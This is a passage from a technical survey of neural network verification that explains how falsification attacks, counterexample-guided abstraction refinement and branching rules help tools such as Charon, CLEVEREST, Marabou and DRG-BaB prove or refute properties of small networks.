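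TensorFuzz was the best falsifier on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but found no violations on DAVE, which has 30,000. DeepFool found 44 violations on the small DAVE network and none on the large one, possibly because it ran with default settings. PGD had an advantage because it restarted until it succeeded or ran out of time, while the other attacks ran once.

These results are from 2021, and the verifiers in the comparison are even older. Today's leading verifiers run their own attacks, so we can infer little about them from the gap in the table. The gap does support running an attack on general properties before trying to prove them.

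### Building a loss directly

A verifier that has its own attack code doesn't need an artificial class label. It can compute a loss from the description of a counterexample. Each condition gets a gap g, which is zero or negative when the condition holds. The loss takes the maximum over conditions that must all hold, and the minimum over alternatives:

loss(x) = minᵢ maxⱼ gᵢⱼ(x)

An input is a counterexample exactly when its loss is zero or less. The loss describes a violation instead of the property, so the minimum and maximum are swapped compared with the margin of Bunel and colleagues. *SOCRATES* (2020) presents a tool that also builds its loss from the formula for a violation, "precondition and not postcondition", and minimises it by guided search. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) applies the idea to image classifiers by proposing attacks on logical rules about which concepts are sufficient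 for a class, with ordinary misclassification as a special case.

The sign of such a loss is always right, but its slope can be useless. A miniature version of DroNet shows why. It has one input x in [−1, 1] and two outputs, c for collision and s for steering:

c(x) = 0.3 − ReLU(x − 0.7), s(x) = x

The property is that whenever c ≤ 0.1, s lies strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. A counterexample therefore needs c ≤ 0.1 and either s ≥ 0.5 or s ≤ −0.5. Since c reaches 0.1 only at x = 0.9, the counterexamples are the inputs from 0.9 to 1. The direct loss is

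min( max(c − 0.1, 0.5 − s), max(c − 0.1, 0.5 + s) )

For the alternative s ≥ 0.5, DNNF's sum is ReLU(c − 0.1) + ReLU(0.5 − s).

| x | −1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| DNNF's sum for s ≥ 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose PGD minimises the direct loss with a step of 0.25. At x = −0.1, the alternative s ≤ −0.5 has the smaller gap and so determines the loss. The attack moves left to −0.35, where the loss is flat, and stops. It could not have succeeded on that side, because c is 0.3 everywhere to the left of 0.7.

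From x = 0.1, the attack moves right to 0.35 and stops again, although the counterexamples are further right. The slope of the maximum depends only on the largest gap. At 0.35 that is the collision gap, which is constant at 0.2, so the slope is zero even though following the steering gap would still move the attack right. The attack succeeds only from starts above 0.7, which make up 15% of the interval.

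DNNF's sum does better here because it keeps the slope of every unmet condition. It is flat only between 0.5 and 0.7, and some runs step over that stretch. Attacking the alternative s ≥ 0.5 on its own succeeds from 30% of starts. But the slopes can cancel. For the alternative s ≤ −0.5, the collision gap shrinks between 0.7 and 0.9 as fast as the steering gap grows, so the sum stays constant.

Differences in units cause problems for both losses. DroNet's collision gap can't exceed 0.9, while its steering gap is in degrees and may be much larger. When it is, the maximum depends only on the steering gap until the steering angle nearly meets its condition, and the collision gap contributes little to the sum. Dividing each gap by the typical size of its output reduces this problem.

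### Agate's single model

DNNF attacks each subproblem separately, in its own copy of the network. Agate, David Shriver's entry in VNN-COMP 2026, uses a similar transformation but merges all the subproblems into a single model, as Ladner and colleagues describe. Agate's attack and its branch and bound both work on that model.

A merged model can evaluate all the alternatives with one shared pass through the original network. But if it combines them with a minimum, an attack on it can follow the wrong alternative, as happened from x = −0.1 in the miniature. Agate's competition results don't show whether the shared pass is worth that risk, because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

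### Following one output at a time

Property-directed testing avoids combining a property's conditions. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) uses the property to choose one output and whether to maximise or minimise it. If the property requires an output to stay below a limit, the paper's tool, FFN, tries to maximise that output. FFN still checks every input it tries against the whole property.

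In the miniature, maximising s leads to the counterexample at x = 1 from any start, because s rises steadily with x and the search doesn't use the flat collision output. Minimising s leads to x = −1, which is not a counterexample. The method works when pushing one output to its extreme also satisfies the other conditions. FFN can try different outputs in turn.

FFN searches without gradients. In each round it samples 30 random points per input from the box and keeps the few best. It then picks one input coordinate and one of the best points, and cuts the box along that coordinate to exclude the worse points. The search ends when FFN finds a counterexample, when every side of the box is shorter than a millionth, or after 60 seconds.

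Das and Mohalik illustrate this with a network on x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], whose output must stay below 15. Three samples give outputs of 8, 14 and 13, with the highest at (6, 4). Two random cuts along x₁ then reduce its range to the single value 6. The next round samples (6, 5), where the output is 16, which violates the property. However, the cuts discarded almost the entire box after three samples, so the search would have missed a counterexample in the discarded region. FFN compensates by restarting with a new random seed.

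One reason Das and Mohalik give for avoiding gradients is that ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere. This is a weak objection, since the gradient is undefined only at isolated kinks and PGD works well on such networks. Flat stretches, where the gradient is zero, are a better reason, as is their other point that sampling works with any activation function.

FFN was compared on ACAS Xu with Neurify and nnenum, a verifier that computes the set of possible outputs. FFN found a counterexample for every instance that nnenum reported as unsafe, and it was usually faster. On one instance it took 0.5 seconds, while Neurify took 6 and nnenum 50. Its reliability varied across instances. Of the 43 networks that violate property 2, it falsified 36 in more than 90 of 100 runs and the other seven less often. For properties 3 and 4, the first random sample was a counterexample on all six unsafe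 instances, so these instances don't test the search.

Property 7 shows the drawback of minimising only one output. It requires that neither "strong left" nor "strong right" ever has the lowest score, but FFN minimises only the score for "strong right". FFN did find a counterexample, but this instance isn't among those it falsified in more than 90 of 100 runs.

### SobolBox and its unsat answers

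SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, also treats the network as a black box. Ladner and colleagues describe the version that entered VNN-COMP 2026. It first checks for counterexamples at the points of a Sobol sequence, a fixed list that covers a box more evenly than random samples do. If it finds none, it refines the regions with the most extreme outputs, first with particle swarm optimisation and then with L-BFGS-B, a local optimiser that stays within the box. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of points through the box, drawing each toward the best points found so far, so one point beyond a flat stretch can pull the others across. Finally, SobolBox searches for counterexamples close to the optima.

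The premise is that violations are most likely near the extremes of the outputs. That fits a property such as "s stays below 0.5", but fits less well if the forbidden values are in the middle of an output's range. The search around the optima only partly makes up for this.

The design has changed several times. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) combined L-BFGS-B with Latin hypercube samples, another way to spread points evenly. The SobolBox entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used Sobol points but no particle swarm.

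If the search finds no counterexample, SobolBox takes the lowest and highest outputs found as the network's output range. It then uses Z3, an automated theorem prover, to check whether any output in this range could violate the property, and returns unsat if none could. Z3's check is sound, but the range comes from samples and may be too small.

For example, suppose a network's output must stay positive on [−1, 1], but it is 0.1 everywhere except in a dip 0.001 wide, where it falls below zero. Even 1,024 evenly spaced samples are about 0.002 apart, so the dip can lie between two of them. The slope outside the dip is zero, so it can't guide the optimisers there. SobolBox would then calculate that the output is always 0.1 and return unsat, although the property is false.

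In the regular track, SobolBox scored 355 sat and 204 unsat answers and received two penalties. Both penalties were on the cGAN benchmark, where a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance. The combined network has only five inputs, which suits sampling, but it has up to 68 million parameters, so its output may vary in complicated ways. The competition penalizes missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts. SobolBox returns a counterexample whenever it answers sat, so false unsat answers are the more likely cause of these penalties.

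The two penalties took away 300 points, more than the 190 that SobolBox could have gained on the other 19 cGAN instances. Over the whole track, however, answering unsat without a proof was likely to raise its score. A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 right ones gain, so SobolBox gains raw points on average as long as fewer than one answer in 16 is wrong. Even if both penalties were for false unsat answers, only about 1% of SobolBox's unsat answers were penalized. An unsat answer generally loses points only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a correct guess scores the same as a proof.

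## Looking for counterexamples inside each subdomain

If the initial attack fails, a verifier can search for a counterexample again during branch and bound. The remaining subdomains are smaller, so an attack has less space to search, and their relaxations are tighter.

A verifier can get new candidate counterexamples either by running an attack inside one subdomain or by taking the input at which the relaxation has its lowest margin and testing it on the real network.

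### Alternating attacks and proofs

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, built a verifier called Charon that attacks every region before trying to prove it. For a classifier and a region of inputs that should all get the same label, Charon works like this:

1. Run PGD inside the region to minimise the margin, and call the result x*.
2. If the margin at x* is zero or negative, stop and return x*.
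3. Otherwise, choose a kind of over-approximation and try to prove the property on the region. If the proof succeeds, the region is finished.
4. Otherwise, cut the region in two and repeat all the steps on each part.

The property is proven once every part is finished. The running example's network f shows how the repeated attacks help. Suppose each attack starts at the centre of its region with a step of 0.25, each cut halves the region, and the proof step uses the linear bounds described earlier.

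| Region | Where the attack ends | Lower bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | x = −1, f = 0.2 | −0.1 | split |
| [−1, 0] | x = −1, f = 0.2 | 0.2 | proven |
| [0, 1] | x = 0, f = 0.6 | −0.1 | split |
| [0, 0.5] | x = 0, f = 0.6 | 0.6 | proven |
| [0.5, 1] | x = 1, f = −0.1 | not needed | counterexample |

The attack on [0, 1] is unlucky. It starts exactly at the peak, where software normally treats the slope of the ReLU as zero, so it follows the gentle slope to the left. On [0.5, 1] the gradient points toward the counterexample, and one step from the centre reaches it. Random starts improve in the same way. A single run succeeds with probability 1/4 on the whole interval, 1/2 on [0, 1] and almost 1 on [0.5, 1]. (Taking the right half first would have skipped two of the five regions, so the order of the subdomains matters too.)

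### Charon's learned policy

Steps 3 and 4 do not specify which over-approximation to use or where to cut. Charon can enclose a layer's possible values in a box or a zonotope, which is a polytope symmetric about its centre. It can also use a union of several boxes or several zonotopes, which is more precise but takes longer to compute. Anderson and colleagues give a two-input network for which one zonotope is not enough to prove the property, because it includes an output where the two classes tie. Using two zonotopes, one for each state of a ReLU, excludes that output and completes the proof.

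A small learned function makes both choices. It receives four numbers:

- the distance from the centre of the region to x*
- the margin at x*
- the size of the network's gradient at x*
- the average side length of the region

The function multiplies these features by a matrix of learned weights and converts the results into decisions. Two of the decisions set the shape (box or zonotope) and the number of shapes in the union. The others determine whether to cut the longest side or the side with the most influence on the correct class's score, and where to place the cut between the centre of the region and x*. A low margin at x* suggests that the proof will need a more precise over-approximation, which is one reason to include the margin as a feature.

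Anderson and colleagues tuned the weights to minimise Charon's total solving time on 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network, counting any property it didn't solve within 700 seconds as 1,400 seconds. A tiny change in a weight can switch Charon from boxes to zonotopes, so this total has no useful gradient, and measuring it for each new set of weights requires another round of verification. They therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the totals measured so far and uses it to pick the next weights to try.

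On f, the failed attack ends at x* = −1, so the policy must make its first cut between −1 and 0, although the most useful place to cut is 0.5. A failed attack can help in choosing where to split, but it can also lead to a poor choice.

### Delta-completeness and why the loop ends

The four steps can run forever. Suppose the margin on [0, 1] is |x − 1/3|, which is zero only at x = 1/3. The region that contains 1/3 never gets a positive lower bound, however small it becomes. If PGD starts at the centre and uses steps such as 0.25 or 0.125, it never lands exactly on 1/3, so Charon would keep halving the region.

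Anderson and colleagues solve this by changing the test in step 2 so that Charon stops when the margin at x* is at most δ, a small positive number that the user chooses. They call such a point a δ-counterexample and prove that the modified algorithm always ends with either a proof or a δ-counterexample. This guarantee is called δ-completeness.

The termination proof relies on two assumptions. Each cut must reduce the diameter of a region, the largest distance between two of its points, by at least a fixed factor λ < 1. The diameter of the over-approximated output set must also be less than some constant K times the diameter of the region. After k cuts of a region with initial diameter D, the output set's diameter is then below

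K · λᵏ · D

For a large enough k, this is less than δ/2. The over-approximated set contains the real output at x*, so every score in the set differs from the corresponding score at x* by less than δ/2, and the difference between two scores changes by less than δ. If the margin at x* is above δ, it stays positive throughout the set and step 3 verifies the region. If the margin is δ or less, step 2 ends the search, so neither case requires another cut.

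For the safe network h, interval arithmetic computes a range at most twice as wide as the region. With δ = 0.01, nine halvings of [−1, 1] are enough to make that range narrower than δ, so the search can't go deeper than that. Five halvings suffice here, because the interval bound on the right half is 0.1 minus the width of the region.

An unsat answer is a proof whatever the value of δ, but a δ-counterexample may satisfy the property. With δ = 0.2, Charon would report one for h as soon as PGD reached the flat stretch at 0.1. Users can check the sign of the margin at the returned point. If it is positive, the point satisfies the property, and the property remains undecided for the region as a whole. A verifier that splits ReLUs doesn't need δ, at least in exact arithmetic.

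To satisfy the assumption about cuts, the cuts must eventually shorten every long side of a region. Keeping each cut away from the region's edge is not enough, although Anderson and colleagues suggest that it is. Halving the short side of a long, thin box barely changes its diameter, so a policy that kept choosing that side would have no fixed λ.

### What Charon's results show

The 2019 experiments used networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. The properties let pixels above a brightness threshold take any value from their original one up to full brightness, while the others stayed fixed. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem. On 585 problems with fully connected networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input region but runs no attack, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

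Charon falsified 123 of the 585 properties, Reluplex falsified one and ReluVal none. This is strong evidence that verifiers of that time needed an attack, but weaker evidence for attacking subdomains. The count doesn't distinguish counterexamples found by the opening attack from those found after splitting, and the opening attack might have found most of them.

The evidence for the learned policy is indirect too. On properties that hold, ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% as many problems as Charon, depending on the network. Anderson and colleagues credit the policy for this gap, since ReluVal splits by a fixed rule. But the two tools also use different over-approximations, which could explain the gap instead. Comparing Charon with a version of itself that splits by a fixed rule would have been a cleaner test.

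### Attacks during branch and bound today

α,β-CROWN also keeps attacking after its opening PGD run. Li and colleagues describe a "more fine-grained falsification" on each subdomain during branch and bound, because counterexamples may be easier to locate in a smaller domain. They write that this ensures that no counterexamples are missed, which is too strong for an attack. What protects against a wrong unsat answer is the bounding. If the attacks keep missing the counterexample, the run may end without an answer.

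In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) describe attacks as the usual source of upper bounds in branch and bound. The general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues computes an upper bound on every subdomain. When the goal is the exact minimum margin, every reduction in the upper bound helps, because the verifier can discard any subdomain whose lower bound is higher. For instance, after finding f(1) = −0.1, it can discard the left half of the interval, where f is at least 0.2. For a yes-or-no question, the threshold for discarding is zero from the start, so an attack changes the outcome only if it finds a real counterexample.

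Confining the attack to a subdomain is simple when the verifier splits inputs, because each subdomain is a smaller box and PGD can clip to it. It is harder when the verifier splits ReLUs, because each subdomain is the part of the original box that satisfies conditions such as "the input to this neuron is at least zero". For a neuron in a deep layer, that condition is not linear in the network's input, so there is no simple way to project a point back into the subdomain.

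An attack can ignore these conditions, since any allowed input that violates the property is a counterexample, whichever subdomain it belongs to. But without them, every attack searches the same original box. The split then helps only if it supplies a better starting point or a different objective. (BaB-Attack, a method built for hard instances, instead searches over activation patterns directly.)

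### Reading a candidate off a linear bound

A better starting point is often already available. Bound propagation produces a linear lower bound on the margin, w·x + b, where w has one coefficient per input. Over a box with lower limits l and upper limits u, the smallest value of this bound is

Σ (wₖlₖ over positive wₖ) + Σ (wₖuₖ over negative wₖ) + b

A verifier already computes the minimum of the linear lower bound to check whether it is positive. The bound reaches this minimum at the corner where each input with a positive coefficient in w is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. Running the real network on that corner shows whether it is a counterexample.

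For f, the first bounding pass gave 0.05 − 0.15x, which is smallest at the corner x = 1. That corner is a counterexample, and PGD started from the centre reached it only after two rounds of splitting.

One valid lower bound on h is 0.25x − 0.15. It is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −0.4, but h(−1) = 0.6, so this candidate counterexample is spurious.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses such corners in DRG-BaB, an extension of α,β-CROWN. For every subdomain that the bounds can't prove, DRG-BaB tests the corner on the real network and stops if the corner violates the property. Otherwise the corner is a spurious counterexample, and DRG-BaB uses it to choose the next ReLU to split.

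The corner depends on which valid bound the verifier uses. In the earlier bound for h, −0.15 + (α − 0.75)x, a slope α of 1 gives the corner −1, and a slope of 0.5 gives the corner 1. At the best slope, 0.75, the coefficient of x is zero, so every input minimises the bound. Li, Song and Li's rule selects the lower limit in that case, which is again x = −1. Optimising α has improved the bound, but the candidate now depends on a tie-breaking convention.

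With more inputs, such ties can decide whether the method works. Consider again the five-input network whose margin is the largest of f(x₁), …, f(x₅), where a PGD run from a random start succeeds about once in a thousand tries. The largest value is at least the average, so one valid lower bound is

0.05 − 0.03(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)

The first bound reaches its minimum at the corner where all five inputs equal 1, which is a counterexample. The largest value is also at least f(x₁), so 0.05 − 0.15x₁ is another valid lower bound, with the same minimum, −0.1. The other four inputs have zero coefficients in this bound, so the rule sets them to −1. The margin there is 0.2, so this candidate is spurious even though the two bounds are equally tight.

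With ReLU splits, the corner may also lie outside its own subdomain. Suppose the verifier fixes the first ReLU of h as inactive, so that x ≤ 0, but leaves the rest of the relaxation unchanged. The bound becomes −0.15 − 0.75x, and its minimiser over the original box is x = 1, where that ReLU is active. Beta-CROWN reduces this problem by including the splits in the bound. A corner outside its subdomain is still worth testing, since it would be a valid counterexample if it violated the property.

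### Narrowing the region first

A linear bound can also show where counterexamples cannot be. The bound 0.05 − 0.15x is positive below x = 1/3, so any counterexample to f must lie in [1/3, 1]. PGD from the centre of that smaller region, x = 2/3, starts beyond the peak and reaches the counterexample at 1 in two steps.

Repeating the calculation narrows the region further. On [1/3, 1], the ReLU's input has a smaller range, so the new bound is 1.15 − 1.25x. That leaves only [0.92, 1], where the ReLU is always active and f equals 1.7 − 1.8x. A third round therefore gives the exact set of counterexamples, from 17/18 to 1.

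CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses this kind of refinement with zonotopes. Its developers write in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it "iteratively encloses the set of unsafe inputs". An empty enclosure would prove the property, and a small one leaves an attack little space to search.

### Candidates from linear programs

A linear program can keep both lower edges of the triangle relaxation, whereas bound propagation replaces them with a single line. The program's solution gives a value for every neuron and every input, and the input values are a candidate counterexample.

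For h, the linear program minimises −0.15 + max(0, x) − 0.75x. The minimum is still −0.15, but only x = 0 attains it. This candidate is still spurious, as it must be for a safe network, but its margin of 0.1 is the true minimum of h, whereas the corner had a margin of 0.6.

A third small network shows a case where this difference changes the answer:

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.1

The margin equals |x| − 0.1, so on [−1, 1] the counterexamples lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The corner rule cannot find one from any linear bound over the whole interval, because the margin is 0.9 at both corners. The linear program finds x = 0 immediately, as does PGD if it starts at the centre.

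| Network | Corner from a linear bound | Linear program | PGD from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (unsafe) | x = 1, margin −0.1 | x = 1, margin −0.1 | margin 0.2, missed |
| h (safe) | x = −1, margin 0.6 | x = 0, margin 0.1 | margin 0.1 |
| g (unsafe) | x = ±1, margin 0.9, missed | x = 0, margin −0.1 | x = 0, margin −0.1 |

The linear program performs better here partly because the networks are tiny. In deeper networks, it relies on looser ranges for the later neurons, and its candidates can be spurious too.

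### What each candidate costs

Once the verifier has the bound, computing a corner takes almost no extra work. Li, Song and Li say that it adds no overhead, which is true of finding the corner, but testing it still takes one forward pass through the network. The verifier can process the corners for a batch of subdomains together on a graphics processor.

PGD takes far more computation than evaluating the corners. With the MATLAB interface's defaults of 64 restarts of 100 steps, it needs up to 6,400 gradient computations per subdomain. Ten thousand subdomains would need up to 64 million, compared with 10,000 forward passes for the corners. A backward bounding pass takes about as long as one gradient computation, so a full attack on every subdomain could easily take longer than the proof search. It makes more sense to use fewer steps and restarts, or to attack only occasionally.

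Li, Song and Li point out that linear programming solvers mostly run on CPUs, so sending each subdomain to a solver would delay the whole batch on the GPU.

Li, Song and Li also reject PGD because a failed attack gives no guarantee that would let the verifier discard the subdomain. That objection applies equally to a spurious corner, since only the bound can justify discarding a subdomain. Their stronger objection is that a failed attack may not help in choosing splits, because the point it returns satisfies the property and may not reveal where the relaxation is wrong.

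Testing a corner takes little compute, so it is worth testing one corner in every subdomain. PGD is still useful because it can find counterexamples like those of g without waiting for a split.

### Attacking from a relaxed solution

VeriNet, which Henriksen and Lomuscio presented in 2020, computes bounds symbolically and solves linear programs during branch and bound. When a linear program's solution turns out to be spurious, VeriNet starts a gradient-based search on the real network from that point.

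The network g shows why a spurious candidate can still be a good starting point for an attack. The corner x = −1 has a margin of 0.9, but four PGD steps of 0.25 lead from there to the counterexample at 0. The relaxed solution only has to be a point from which the network's real gradient leads to a counterexample. This approach also works with ReLU splits, because each split changes the relaxed solution and so gives the attack a new starting point, even though the input box stays the same.

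Starting an attack from the relaxation's minimiser isn't always better than starting from a random point. If the relaxation is very loose, its minimiser may be far from any counterexample. Also trying a few random starts guards against this and adds little compute.

### Repairing a relaxed solution in Marabou

Wu and colleagues (2022) added a different kind of local search to Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex. The search starts with a violation in the relaxed network and tries to remove the relaxation's errors, instead of moving an input through the real network.

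For a ReLU with input z and output y, the relaxation guarantees y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The real ReLU satisfies at least one of these with equality. Its error is therefore

min(y, y − z)

which is zero exactly when the neuron behaves correctly. The sum of these errors over all ReLUs is the sum of infeasibilities. Marabou requires the relaxed output to violate the property and tries to bring this sum down to zero. If it succeeds, every ReLU is exact and the solution is a real counterexample, apart from rounding errors.

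A sum of minima is not a linear function, so a linear program can't minimise it directly. Marabou picks one of the two terms for each ReLU, y for inactive or y − z for active, and solves the resulting linear program. It then switches the term for one ReLU and solves again. It keeps switches that reduce the sum and sometimes accepts one that increases it, so that the search can escape a local minimum.

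Suppose the search first guesses that the ReLU in f is inactive. It then minimises y. The lowest value that still allows a violation is y = 1/3, at x = 1/3. The real ReLU outputs zero there, so this input is not a counterexample. If the search changes its guess to active, it minimises y − (x − 0.5) instead. The minimum is zero, reached at every x from 17/18 to 1, and all of these inputs are real counterexamples.

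With one ReLU, this is the same as trying both cases, but with a hundred there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible guesses, and the local search tries only a few. It can fail even if a counterexample exists, so Marabou still splits when the search gets stuck. Each new guess also requires solving another linear program, which makes the method hard to run on large batches of subdomains.

### Exact pieces in nnenum

nnenum represents sets of values as star sets. A star set consists of linear constraints on some variables and a linear map from those variables to the values in a layer. In exact mode, nnenum splits the set whenever a ReLU could be either active or inactive, so every final set corresponds to one linear piece of the network. A linear program can then check whether the piece contains a violation, and any input it returns is a real counterexample. For f, the pieces are [−1, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], and the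 second contains the violation.

When a property fails, NNV can use exact analysis to construct the complete set of inputs that violate it, according to the NNV description that Ladner and colleagues include. A single counterexample is enough for a sat answer, but the full set shows how much of the input region is affected.

Enumerating every piece quickly becomes impractical. Bak's execution-guided overapproximation, developed for nnenum in 2020, combines enumeration with overapproximations that can verify large parts of the input set without visiting each piece. A violation found in an overapproximated part may again be spurious, so it must be tested on the real network.

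According to its documentation, nnenum was the only tool in the 2020 competition to verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks, and it took less than ten seconds on each. Those networks have few inputs and neurons, which suits a method based on exact pieces. In 2026, nnenum finished eleventh of thirteen, but it entered only about half the benchmarks in the regular track, so its rank reflects coverage as well as speed.

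## Using failed counterexamples to choose the next split

A spurious counterexample shows where the relaxation is inaccurate, even though it can't prove or disprove the property. In the safe network h, one valid bound allows a margin of −0.4 at x = −1, where the real margin is 0.6. If the verifier can identify which neurons cause that difference, it can split one of them next.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

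The idea comes from model checking, a way of verifying hardware and software by exploring every state that a system can reach. Its full name is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. The verifier works on an abstraction, a simplified system that allows everything the real one can do and usually more:

1. Build an abstraction of the system.
2. Look for a violation in the abstraction. If there provably is none, the real system has none either, and the answer is unsat.
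3. Test any violation on the real system. If it is a violation there too, the answer is sat.
4. Otherwise, make the abstraction more precise where it was wrong, and go back to step 2.

Without step 3, the verifier could report violations that exist only in its own model. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes this test as the reason a negative result needs extra analysis.

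For a neural network, the abstraction can be a smaller network or a relaxation of the full one. Branch and bound already follows most of the loop. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that tests the relaxation's counterexample before each split. Branch and bound still lacks the link between steps 3 and 4, because the usual rules for choosing which ReLU to split don't use the failed counterexample.

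### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use a smaller network as the abstraction. Suppose the property is that a network's single output never exceeds c. They merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is at least as high as the original's for every input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds c, the original's doesn't either.

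Two neurons can merge safely only if they affect the output in the same way. Elboher and colleagues therefore first replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies and divide its outgoing connections among them, so that each copy has outgoing weights of one sign and moves the output in one direction. Copies of the same type in the same layer can then merge. If increasing their values increases the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their incoming weights on each connection. Otherwise, it takes the smaller. In both cases, it takes the sum of their outgoing weights. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

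In their example, three neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) from inputs that are never negative, and all three raise the output. The merged neuron computes ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). Suppose the verifier returns the spurious counterexample (1, 0). The original neurons have values of 1, 4 and 2 there, while the merged neuron has a value of 4. The refinement rule multiplies each neuron's error in value by its largest error in an incoming weight:

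- first neuron: 3 × 3 = 9
- second neuron: 0
- third neuron: 2 × 2 = 4

The first neuron has the highest score, so the rule separates it and leaves the other two merged. The loop always ends because, after enough separations, the abstract network is the same as the original.

This rule ignores the outgoing weights. At (1, 0), separating the first neuron lowers the abstract output by 3 times that neuron's outgoing weight, while separating the third lowers it by 2 times the third's. If the third neuron has a much larger outgoing weight, the rule leads to separating the worse neuron. This adds rounds but doesn't affect soundness.

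Elboher and colleagues used Marabou to verify the abstract networks and compared this combination with Marabou alone on ACAS Xu, with a limit of 20 hours per problem. On 90 problems about distant aircraft, the combination solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. On those both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. On 900 robustness problems, the combination was also faster at the median (0.026 seconds against 15.07), but it solved only 805, while Marabou alone solved 893. A coarse abstraction makes many problems easy, but some need so many refinements that verifying the original network would have been better.

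On the 90 distant-aircraft problems, the final networks had 385 neurons on average, more than the 310 in the originals, because the rewriting had first increased the number to about 1,200. Later work, including *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) and *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), builds on the same merging method.

### CLEVEREST: attacking the abstract network

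This loop spends most of its time in step 2, where Marabou checks one abstract network after another. The early networks are so coarse that violations are easy to find. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacks each abstract network with PGD before calling the verifier. If the attack finds a violation, the tool tests it on the real network. It returns sat if the violation holds there, and otherwise refines the abstraction and attacks again. It calls Marabou only when the attack fails, so every unsat answer still requires Marabou.

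CLEVEREST also uses attacks to decide how far to merge. It starts from the rewritten network, merges one pair of neurons at a time, and runs an attack after each merge. When an attack succeeds, the tool goes back to the last network on which the attack failed and starts the loop from there.

Zhao and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on the same 90 distant-aircraft problems, with a limit of three hours each. The attack used only 10 restarts of 10 steps.

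| Initial abstraction | Attack in the loop | Solved (of 90) | Calls to Marabou per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge everything | no | 41 | 2.24 |
| Merge until an attack succeeds | no | 55 | 2.49 |
| Merge everything | yes | 61 | 1.09 |
| Merge until an attack succeeds | yes | 62 | 1.00 |

All 90 properties are true, so one call per problem is the minimum. Testing took 0.26 seconds per problem on average, compared with about 1,007 seconds for verification. On the problems that both the first and the last version solved, the average time fell from 3,584 seconds to 2,076.

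The increase from 41 to 62 overstates the gain in speed. The first version failed on 28 of the 90 problems because Marabou reported a proof for an abstract network that actually had a counterexample. Its developers traced this numerical error to networks with both very small and very large weights. The attack avoids these errors by finding the counterexamples before Marabou runs, so part of the increase comes from avoiding errors, not from speed. The second version had no such errors, so the rise from 55 to 62 is a better measure of what attacks in the loop add.

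On the 900 robustness problems, attacks in the loop raised the number solved from 860 to 877, with an average speed-up of almost 30 times. Nearly all these properties are false, and the attack refuted most of them without calling Marabou. Both versions attack the real network before they merge anything, but the version without attacks in the loop uses a successful attack only to stop merging. Marabou then has to search for a counterexample even though the tool already has one. Avoiding this repeated search probably accounts for much of the speed-up.

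Zhao and colleagues compared CLEVEREST only with Elboher and colleagues' tool, which it extends. nnenum's ACAS Xu times in the 2020 competition were far shorter than CLEVEREST's, although the properties weren't all the same.

### BaBSR and FSB

Branch-and-bound verifiers keep every neuron and refine the relaxation by splitting. The ideal rule would compute bounds for both parts of every possible split and choose the best split, but this is far too slow with thousands of unstable ReLUs, so practical rules approximate it.

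BaBSR, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would improve the lower bound. It scores all the unstable ReLUs in one backward pass through the network. To keep the calculation this short, it ignores how a split would change the bound's coefficients in earlier layers.

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduces filtered smart branching (FSB). FSB uses two BaBSR-type scores to pick at most two candidate splits per layer, then tests each one by computing bounds for both of its parts. It chooses the split whose worse part has the highest bound. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls FSB the current state-of-the-art rule in α,β-CROWN.

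Neither rule uses a failed counterexample. Marabou's best rule comes closer, because a failed local search still helps to choose the split. The search tries to reduce the sum of infeasibilities to zero, and the rule splits the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on that sum.

### DRG-BaB's loop and score

DRG-BaB, the extension of α,β-CROWN by Li, Song and Li, applies the CEGAR loop to the relaxation. The linear bounds on a subdomain are the abstraction, and the corner where the bound on the margin is lowest is the candidate counterexample. If evaluating the real network at this corner shows that the counterexample is spurious, DRG-BaB scores every unstable ReLU at the corner and splits the highest-scoring one.

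The score combines a neuron's influence on the bound with the relaxation's error at the corner. Let A be the neuron's coefficient in the linear lower bound on the margin, z* the input it receives at the corner, and l and u the limits of its range. If A is negative, the score is

|A| · ( u(z* − l)/(u − l) − ReLU(z*) )

The bracketed term is the height of the triangle's upper edge above the actual ReLU at z*. If A is positive, the score is zero.

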